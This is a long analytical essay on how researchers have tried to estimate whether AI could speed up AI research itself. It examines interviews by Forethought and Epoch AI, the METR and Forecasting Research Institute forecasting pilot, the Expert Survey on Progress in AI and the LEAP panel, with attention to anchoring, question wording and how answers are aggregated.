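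Small experiments need little compute, and the main limit on running them is the time it takes to code them. Copies that write code 30 times faster could therefore test many more ideas. But some methods work only at a large scale. One respondent gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have given up on one of the most useful methods in the field. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same point, because only experiments near the largest scale count in the second.

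Some improvements need few experiments. Respondents mentioned better prompts, software that helps a model carry out longer tasks, and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little extra training. One respondent would have most of the copies write training data so that the next model could learn from their combined work.

The estimates of separate gains don't closely match the overall estimates. Researcher 3's four figures multiply to at least 400x, but their overall estimate is 20x. Researcher 5's figures multiply to about 1.5x at most, but their overall estimate is 3x to 10x. Multiplying the gains is too simple, since they overlap and the copies would also code and think faster. Still, nobody seems to have built an overall estimate from its parts, and the gap between 400x and 20x is a reason to treat both numbers as impressions.

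### Owen's interviews about everyday work

In *Automation of AI R&D*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) first asked eight AI researchers and engineers what they did on a typical day and which of these tasks AI might take over within five years. He then showed them two test tasks for AI and asked what it would mean for their work if an AI could do such things. His interviews therefore produced a description of the job and some estimates of time saved, but no speed-up multiple for the whole field.

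Participants described research as a cycle of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Choosing what to work on took little time but largely determined whether a project was worth doing. Coding and debugging took much of the time, and all eight participants expected automation to concentrate on this kind of implementation work. Two thought that within five years AI would carry out experiments described in ordinary language, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected a modest effect. One participant thought it optimistic to expect a 20–50% improvement from an assistant.

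The first test task was to replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates words in a text to each other, with a version that computes fewer of these relations, and to measure the results. One participant said that an AI capable of such work would automate 60% of their time, which limits the speed-up to 2.5x if the other 40% stays the same. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both were imagining the same ability, but they disagreed about how much of research consists of well-defined tasks. One of them also believed that writing the code yourself is part of understanding a new idea.

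The second task was to fix an error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight researchers thought an AI that could do this would meaningfully speed up research. The two who expected the least automation also saw the least benefit from an AI that passed the tests. A single question about the future pace of research would not have separated their doubts about AI's progress from their doubts about its usefulness.

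Three participants were concerned that AI agents might need a lot of computing power, and that companies might prefer to use it for experiments. This problem doesn't arise in Forethought's scenario because the copies have their own computers.

### What has happened to these capabilities

Owen chose test tasks that were too hard for the AI of 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI reported having an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. Owen classed two participants as extremely optimistic, and much of what they described for 2029 arrived in two years.

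Debugging also went much as they expected. OpenAI reports that researchers ask for technical help less often in one of its main internal channels, and that one support team has stopped holding office hours. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

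Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence that planning is harder to automate, because a decision about what to study next takes a few sentences, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. OpenAI sorted this text with a successor to Owen's task list, Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). In it, three researchers divide the work into more than sixty tasks and use their own judgement to rate how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5.

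Forethought's scenario is still far off. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, though a day of agent time isn't necessarily equivalent to a day of human work. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI had also added so much computing power since 2025 that the agents' contribution is unclear. OpenAI thinks computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, much as Forethought's respondents argued in 2024.

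### What a conversation adds, and what it costs

An interviewer can find out how someone has understood a question. Forethought's script contains answers to likely queries, such as whether the copies need their own computing power and whether they can switch jobs. The biomedical researchers in Vienna had nobody to ask whether a 25x speed-up was supposed to include months of waiting for an animal to recover. Interviews can also reveal which assumption produces a number. A form would have recorded only 1.5x for Researcher 1 and 10x for Researcher 4, without showing that the answer depends on how long experiments run.

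Forethought's sample was very small. It found its five respondents through professional contacts, and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. For a later study with wider recruitment, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, so researchers outside Forethought's circle also make this argument, although it was less dominant in the later study than in Forethought's.

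Field and colleagues also found that people at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field lists explanations his interviewees gave: believers are more likely to join these companies, employees see progress at first hand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. A sample drawn entirely from such companies probably leans towards large speed-ups, which makes Researcher 1's 1.5x more striking.

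The interviewer may have influenced the answers as well. In the script, the interviewer says early on that they are "really curious about the bottlenecks", and later asks twice for any others. That could have lowered the estimates, while the questions about ways around each bottleneck could have raised them. One respondent was glad to hear that other people thought computing power would be a bottleneck, so someone had evidently told them. If respondents heard this before giving their estimates, their agreement about it is weaker evidence.

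### Whether the number 30 acted as an anchor

Respondents heard "30" several times before they gave any estimate, since it was both the number of copies and their speed. They may never have heard "900", the product of the two, which doesn't appear in the script. All of the overall estimates are below 30x, as one would expect if people had started from 30 and adjusted downwards. But they also had a good reason to stay below 30x, because work that can't be divided among the copies can't go more than 30 times faster. The 30x figure also described the speed of thought rather than the speed of progress, and anchors tend to have weaker effects when they measure something other than what is being estimated.

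Respondents could also have anchored on their own first answers. Researcher 1 gave 1.5x for both the past project and the first three years of overall progress, and Researcher 4 gave 10x for both. This may be good reasoning, since a project they have done is a sensible guide to the near future, or they may have failed to adjust for the many projects in the field that depend more, or less, on large experiments than their own did.

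Everyone heard the same scenario, so the interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. Interviewers could tell a second group that the copies think 300 times as fast. Someone who believes that experiments take two thirds of a project's time should still estimate a speed-up of about 1.5x, and someone who puts their share at 7% should estimate about 14x instead of 10x. If people who said that experiments limit the speed-up gave much larger answers than these, the number in the scenario would be influencing them more than their own argument.

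## Forecasting the probability that AI progress triples in speed

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a pilot study in which 18 people estimated the probability of a large speed-up in AI progress, rather than its size. Eight were experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and five of them had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research. The other ten were superforecasters, selected for their past accuracy.

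AI companies and evaluators such as METR already test how well AI does research tasks, but experts disagree about what a high score would mean for the pace of progress. So the forecasters also estimated the probability assuming that AI had achieved particular results.

### Six years of growth in two

The event occurs if, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown 4x, because matching the new model with the old algorithms would take four times the old model's computing power.

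Because these factors multiply from year to year, tripling the speed means much more than tripling the yearly factor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that the computing power for training the largest models has grown about 5x per year, and cite an estimate of 3x per year for algorithmic efficiency. Together these give 15x per year:

**six years at the old pace: 15⁶ = about 11 million**

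**two years at triple the pace: 15³ × 15³ = about 11 million**

The yearly factor would have to rise from 15x to 15³, or 3,375x. If computing power kept growing 5x per year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 675x, compared with 3x before. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would have to improve almost six times as fast. The forecasters also expected any acceleration to come mainly from better methods. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

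Nobody knows exactly how much effective compute grew during the reference period. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence can't rule out yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2x to 6x. Over six years, this range puts growth in effective compute between 1 million-fold and 729 million-fold.

### Why the question needs an imagined panel

Measuring effective compute requires deciding when two models perform equally well. METR asks how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Nobody can run this experiment for 2018 and 2024, because it would take millions of times the computing power of a 2018 model.

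No single benchmark can replace the experiment either, because a test that a 2018 model could partly pass would be far too easy for a 2024 model. Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't capture gains from later training, including gains in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR and FRI therefore defined equal performance by the judgment of a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other tests to compare the models' economic value.

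The forecasters were thus predicting another group's judgement, and scoring their answers requires convening such a panel or finding a substitute. Two panels might also disagree if they measured progress on models of different sizes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency in initial training improved 1.5x per year for small models and 2.5x for the largest.

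Judging models by economic value also affects what counts as progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. It describes a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities as more likely in the near term. If AI quickly got better at optimising code but barely improved at most other jobs, the panel might find much less than a threefold acceleration.

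### What would change the forecasters' minds

The experts' median probability for the event was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The table shows how the answers changed under three conditions.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
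| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Some much more sceptical |

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else turns out to be true. Comparing conditional forecasts shows which observation could bring the groups closer together. Their unconditional forecasts are 12 percentage points apart, but the gap would shrink to 2.5 points if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. METR therefore concludes that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement. An organisation that can run only one new test should choose month-long projects over day-long tasks.

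Conditional forecasts also limit how likely a forecaster can consistently think the condition is. Someone who gives the event an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI wins the month-long projects, can give AI at most a 44% chance (8/18) of winning them, because a higher chance would push her overall forecast above 8%. If she gives it 25%, learning that AI had failed to win them should lower her forecast to just under 5%. The 8% and 18% are medians that may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what the superforecasters as a group believed.

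The experts' shift of half a point has two possible explanations. They may already have been nearly certain that AI would win such projects, and so would have learned little from the news. Or they may have thought that winning them would hardly affect the pace of progress. The probability they gave to AI winning such projects would help to distinguish these explanations.

The day-long tasks came from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, which forecasters dismissed for different reasons in their comments. One expected AI to surpass humans at coding by default, so a high score would be no surprise. Another put the chance of such a score at 50% or more, but thought developers would end up training for the test, perhaps unintentionally, without making the AI better at other work. A third thought the tasks were too short and too easy to measure novelty and open-ended planning.

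The experts thought a tripling was far more likely if AI could replace researchers than if it could win month-long projects, but not certain even then. Forethought's interviewees, who imagined a much larger and faster AI workforce, gave a median speed-up of 3.3x, only just above the pilot's threshold of 3x.

A conditional forecast can be higher even if the condition wouldn't cause the acceleration. If AI outperforms researchers by 2027, progress must already have been fast, perhaps because of heavy investment, and fast progress is itself a reason to expect more of it.

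The two years must also end before 2029, so the last eligible period starts in January 2027. If AI matched the best researchers only at the end of 2027, and progress kept its old pace until then, 2028 would need five years' worth of growth at that pace. Someone confident that AI will triple the pace of progress by 2031 could therefore still give the event a low probability.

### Where the groups stayed apart

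The pilot also covered four extreme events in society, involving disasters on the scale of COVID and global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. METR chose these as rough signs of instability or extremely rapid growth. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, a difference of at least 36-fold.

Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them remained. For example, doubling both estimates would have turned 18% into 36% and 0.5% into 1%. Observing that AI progress had sped up would therefore do little to resolve this disagreement, unlike the one about the pace of progress.

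Part of the gap may come from how people interpreted the acceleration. The experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, so some people may have estimated the risks of a world with AGI and others those of a world with better software. But a clearer definition would not have removed the whole disagreement, because the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects. They expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent them.

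METR reports signs that participants also interpreted other concepts in the study differently, even though it tried to define them. A threefold acceleration of effective compute is easy to confuse with three times as many useful inventions, or with an economy that grows three times as fast.

### Eighteen people and one threshold

With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so a rise from 20% to 20.5% could mean that one of those two people raised their answer by one percentage point. METR also warns that some of the summary figures are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. A median can hide such disagreement. If five superforecasters had answered 0.1% and the other five 16%, the median would have been about 8%, even though none of them gave that answer.

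METR acknowledges that the experts don't represent AI experts in general. All eight had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and people interested in the subject may be more likely than other researchers to expect dramatic change. The superforecasters' record on other subjects is a reason to take them seriously, but it is weaker evidence about an event without precedent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both kinds of forecaster underestimated AI progress on several earlier benchmarks, so their forecasts of 20% and 8% could be too low. However, forecasting a test score is a different task from forecasting the growth of effective compute.

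The reference period acts as an anchor value. Everyone considered six years of progress happening in two years, which presents 3x as a natural threshold. No group considered 2x or 5x instead, so we can't tell whether a higher threshold would have made 3x look modest.

The choice of years also affects what people imagine. Between 2018 and 2024, language models went from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and companies could multiply their spending because it started low. METR notes that even keeping up the present rate of progress may require unsustainable investment. Forecasters may find a repeat at triple speed almost impossible if they think about budgets, but plausible if they think about how suddenly ChatGPT arrived.

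METR's introduction encourages the second way of thinking by describing the event as the past three years of improvements, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. The formal question uses 2018–2024, and the two descriptions set the same threshold only if progress was equally fast in both periods. Organisers of a larger study could randomly assign each forecaster one of the two descriptions and compare the answers.

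### How later work uses the figures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the pilot's forecast as "an 8–20% chance" of the event. These figures are the medians of two groups, 8% for superforecasters and 20% for experts, not the bounds of an uncertainty range, and individual answers may lie far outside them. Bengio and colleagues give the two medians separately, but then write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. Only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, as the experts' was already at 20% and hardly moved.

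*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 forecast a 60% chance that an AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. His 60% is compatible with the pilot's 20%, which was about the speed of progress. An AI could build its successor without tripling that speed if experiments and training runs still took months.

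### What has happened by December 2026

AI has broadly met the day-long condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, although the models still often fail at complex debugging. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier results in which AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. This is rapid progress, but the forecasters had said that meeting the condition would barely change their estimates.

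Public evidence doesn't yet show that AI has met the month-long condition. Forty hours is one working week, and a well-defined optimisation problem doesn't involve choosing what to investigate. Experts also disagree about whether AI can replace human researchers. OpenAI's automated research intern, for example, still works under human direction.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up, but not on the measure the forecasters used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, apparently because of reasoning models. But capability scores can rise faster without a matching change in effective compute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but this estimate covers only one company and uses a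 different baseline.

A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI's contribution to research is growing but is not yet enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. That would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that figure is right, and AI had given them no benefit before, the gain is only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09).

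The pace of progress could still triple without progress becoming self-sustaining if companies increased their computing power fast enough, but both groups of forecasters thought that unlikely. The last eligible period is about to begin. Even if progress ran at twice its 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would have to run at four times that pace in 2028 to qualify.

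## How question wording changed the answers in two large expert surveys

The METR pilot had so few forecasters that one or two people could shift a median. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoid this problem by surveying hundreds or thousands of people. But if a question's wording pushes most answers in the same direction, a larger sample makes the result more precise without bringing it closer to what respondents believe.

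### Sampling 2,778 AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave. The team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team offered each person $50 because payment had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI's risks had little reason to sign up or stay away because of those views.

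The team compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. This may have affected answers to questions about acceleration, since Field and colleagues found that people at leading AI companies saw a clearer path to automated research than academics did.

Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes. Because chance also decided who saw which version of a question, the groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the versions themselves. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the team deliberately kept several versions because earlier waves had shown that the choice of version affected the answers.

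The team also tested new questions by having people think aloud while they answered. Some respondents still misunderstood the questions. About 3% of the answers about dates gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 60% chance that AI can do something within ten years but only 30% within twenty. Some respondents had apparently divided 100% among the dates. The team excluded these answers.

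### Naming a year or naming a probability

For every question about when AI would be able to do something, half the respondents received what Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probabilities version and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received the fixed-years version and gave the probability that AI would be able to do it within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions measure points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should give about the same result.

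Adamczewski (2024) published the unprocessed answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows the median answers for when AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Version | Lowest point | Middle point | Highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

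The chance reaches 50% after 20 years in one version of the question and after 40 in the fixed-years version. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, they got 17 and 34 years, again a factor of two. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

The years and percentages in the questions may act as anchor values. Someone who sees "40 years" may take it as a hint about the relevant timescale. However, the results don't fit the pattern in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which people who judged the probability of a given value stayed closer to even odds than people who supplied the value themselves. That pattern would make the fixed-years answers higher for the near future and lower for the distant future, but here they are lower throughout.

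A speed-up survey that uses only one of these two forms can't show how much the form contributes to the result.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The largest wording effect in the survey came mainly from how the questions defined the milestone, rather than from numbers. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

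The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. Earlier waves also had a large gap, about 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

An occupation consists of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause. Their paper and its earlier version, also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), suggest several possibilities.

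One difference between the questions is that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This can't explain much of the gap between the answers. In the fixed-years version, the median chance of success within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. If the assumption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to consider a major disruption of science about 93% likely (1 − 2/30). The calculation is rough because the two medians come from different people, but hardly any AI researcher can be that pessimistic.

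The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. Before considering all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated its date. Many named jobs in computing, mathematics or science, which they know well enough to see why they would be hard to automate. Someone who has given a late date for one occupation can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations.

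Respondents may also have understood the words differently. Based on their tests of the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have thought about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction.

The survey's other results suggest that many respondents didn't take "every task" literally. Their combined forecast was 24 years for every task, but 27 years for solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics without human help. They also expected AI to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do every task. An AI that can do every task can do all of these, so the date for every task should be at least as late as the latest of them. Perhaps respondents thought of a typical task when asked about "every task" and of difficult ones when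 given a list of occupations. If so, 2047 is too early to represent what they believed, though 2116 may still be too late.

A third method gave a result closer to 2047. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. But this method provides little information about the areas that will take longest, which determine when AI can do everything.

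The team has enough respondents that it could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to different versions of the question about occupations. One version would add the assumption about science, another would leave out the preceding jobs, and a third would remind respondents that physical work counts. If the gap nearly disappeared with one version, the explanation tested by that version would be the likely one.

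The same problem could easily affect speed-up surveys. Respondents may think of different obstacles when asked "How much faster could AI do each task in your project?" than when asked "How much faster could AI complete your project?", even if they know that the project consists of those tasks.

Other changes in wording matter less. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, adding research on bias to a list of examples made no detectable difference. Their results on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment are more troubling. The median was 5% when the question asked about any future advance in AI as the cause, but 10% when it mentioned people's inability to control AI, even though the more specific event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it.

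### The chance of a tenfold acceleration

About 300 respondents to the 2023 survey answered the question, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The argument was that if AI does "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order ..." (more than ten times as fast).

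Other respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence, or the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by those times. The table gives the medians.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for a tenfold acceleration is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
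| Dramatically faster progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, respondents assessed an argument that the feedback loop *could* make research ten times faster, so their answers don't amount to an even chance that it will. A respondent could agree completely and still think a tenfold acceleration unlikely, for example because she expects governments to prevent it. Another might reject the argument because he expects the acceleration to take eight years. In a caption, Grace and colleagues themselves describe the answers as the likelihood that progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of high-level machine intelligence, a starting point that isn't in the argument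 respondents assessed.

The answers are at least numerically compatible. If dramatic acceleration has a 20% chance of occurring within two years and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance within five years is 43% (1 − 0.8^2.5), which falls in the 41–60% range. The chance within thirty years would be 96%, so the median of 80% suggests that many respondents doubt it will ever happen. However, some respondents may not have taken "dramatically" to mean tenfold.

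The stable answers in the first row also may not reflect a definite view, because "about even chance" was the middle of five options, and people who have no idea often choose the middle. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for AI that could do every task moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, but the medians for what would happen afterwards didn't change. Respondents may have changed their minds only about when such AI would arrive, or they may never have had a definite view about what would follow.

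A question about a hypothetical past slowdown, the reverse of a speed-up question, had similar problems. Respondents imagined that AI research had received only half as much researcher effort, funding or other inputs over the previous decade, and estimated how much less progress there would have been. Far more people than the team expected answered 0% (no effect) or 100% (no progress at all). Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. If AI researchers have trouble estimating a slowdown in their own field's recent past, they are unlikely to find it easier to estimate a speed-up from future AI.

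### From thousands of answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date from the survey answers, and no respondent gave it as an answer. They first fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The fitted curves sometimes misrepresent individual answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers, the combined result hardly changed, since most of the original curves fit reasonably well.

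The choice between mean and median makes a much bigger difference. Suppose five people give a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% chance that AI will triple the speed of research. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. Reporting either number alone hides the split between the three low answers and the two high ones. Forecasts for automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 show this kind of split, with many answers near 0% and many near 100%.

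Averaging the years themselves would be even worse. Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years, so a few such answers largely determine the mean. The mean time until a 50% chance of automating all occupations is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. A speed-up survey would have the same problem if one person answered "a million times".

Adamczewski recommends the median and combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table compares the results with Adamczewski's recalculation by the original method, which gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.

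| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 shows how much a minority can affect the mean. If almost a fifth of respondents think that AI will never replace every occupation, the average can't reach 80% until nearly everyone else is certain. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but also finds the mean's treatment of extreme answers hard to defend. A sceptic's answer of 0.1% affects the mean almost exactly as 1% would, although it is ten times smaller.

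Combining the two questions into a single figure makes it harder to quote only one of the answers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of them reported only the earlier date, for tasks, and none reported only the later one. But if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date of 2073 isn't an answer to either of them, and a reader who sees only that year won't learn that one change of wording can move the forecast by decades. The spread between individuals is more informative. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

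### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. In the first wave, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, so people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. It can also do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. Cutting three years to three weeks would be a speed-up of 52x, so the question directly concerns how much AI could speed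 up research. But the same scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and develops cancer treatments by itself. A participant who expects a 50x speed-up in mathematics and hardly any progress in medicine has to choose one scenario for all of these abilities together.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario was fast. The main complaint was that no option described stagnation or small improvements. People who see only three options may treat the slowest as the least that could reasonably happen, and raise their expectations. As evidence, Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is weak because the robots in the slow scenario work slowly and need a consistent environment and occasional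 help.

The slow scenario turned out to be unambitious for software. METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, at least when the answers can be checked. This doesn't settle the objection to the question's design, because a scenario can come true and still have influenced the people who read it.

Connacher Murphy, who helped write the panel's report, replied in a personal capacity that participants had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so someone who expected almost no progress could choose "slow". Murphy also argued that more scenarios would have lengthened a demanding survey, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

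Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that participants gave the slow scenario only 28%, so they evidently didn't consider it a very high bar. Bouchard answered, correctly, that the low figure can't rule out a wording effect, because the wording may have produced that figure. Measuring the effect would require showing a random part of the panel a second version with a slower option. The average expert gave about half of the total to the moderate scenario, perhaps partly because it was in the middle, as with the time ranges in OpenAI's survey.

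### A share of votes reported as a probability

Bouchard's other objection led to a correction. The institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. Predicting the share of panelists who will choose a scenario is different from estimating its probability, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving her a 55% chance of winning.

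The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the vote share, in a simplified version of titotal's example, is:

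**0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = about 35%**

This is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

An expert who shares these expectations about the panel and predicts that 23% will choose "rapid" must believe that rapid progress has a chance of only about 5% (3/65). If she instead expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, she believes the chance is 23%. The same reported figure can therefore reflect very different opinions about AI, depending on what experts think of their fellow panelists.

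Many participants probably didn't reason this way, and some may simply have given their own probability. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misunderstood the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The scenarios and instructions filled three and a half pages, and the question wasn't repeated at the end. The forecasters in the METR pilot also had to imagine a panel's judgement, but they estimated the probability of a verdict instead of a share of votes.

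The institute used the complicated question so that it could reward accurate forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also argued that asking about other experts separates a stubborn person's own view from the likely view of the group. According to titotal, one question can't separate the two, because an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

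Murphy agreed in November 2025 to add the words "best matching" to the results. By 2 December, the institute had gone further and corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but it no longer answers the question most readers have. For future waves, titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common answer, and then for the vote share if a given scenario comes true. The institute could score the last two answers and use the first to report what experts believe. Karger considered the effect on the report small because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair judgment of the report, but the figure had also appeared twice in the post that introduced it.

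### Later waves and scientific discovery

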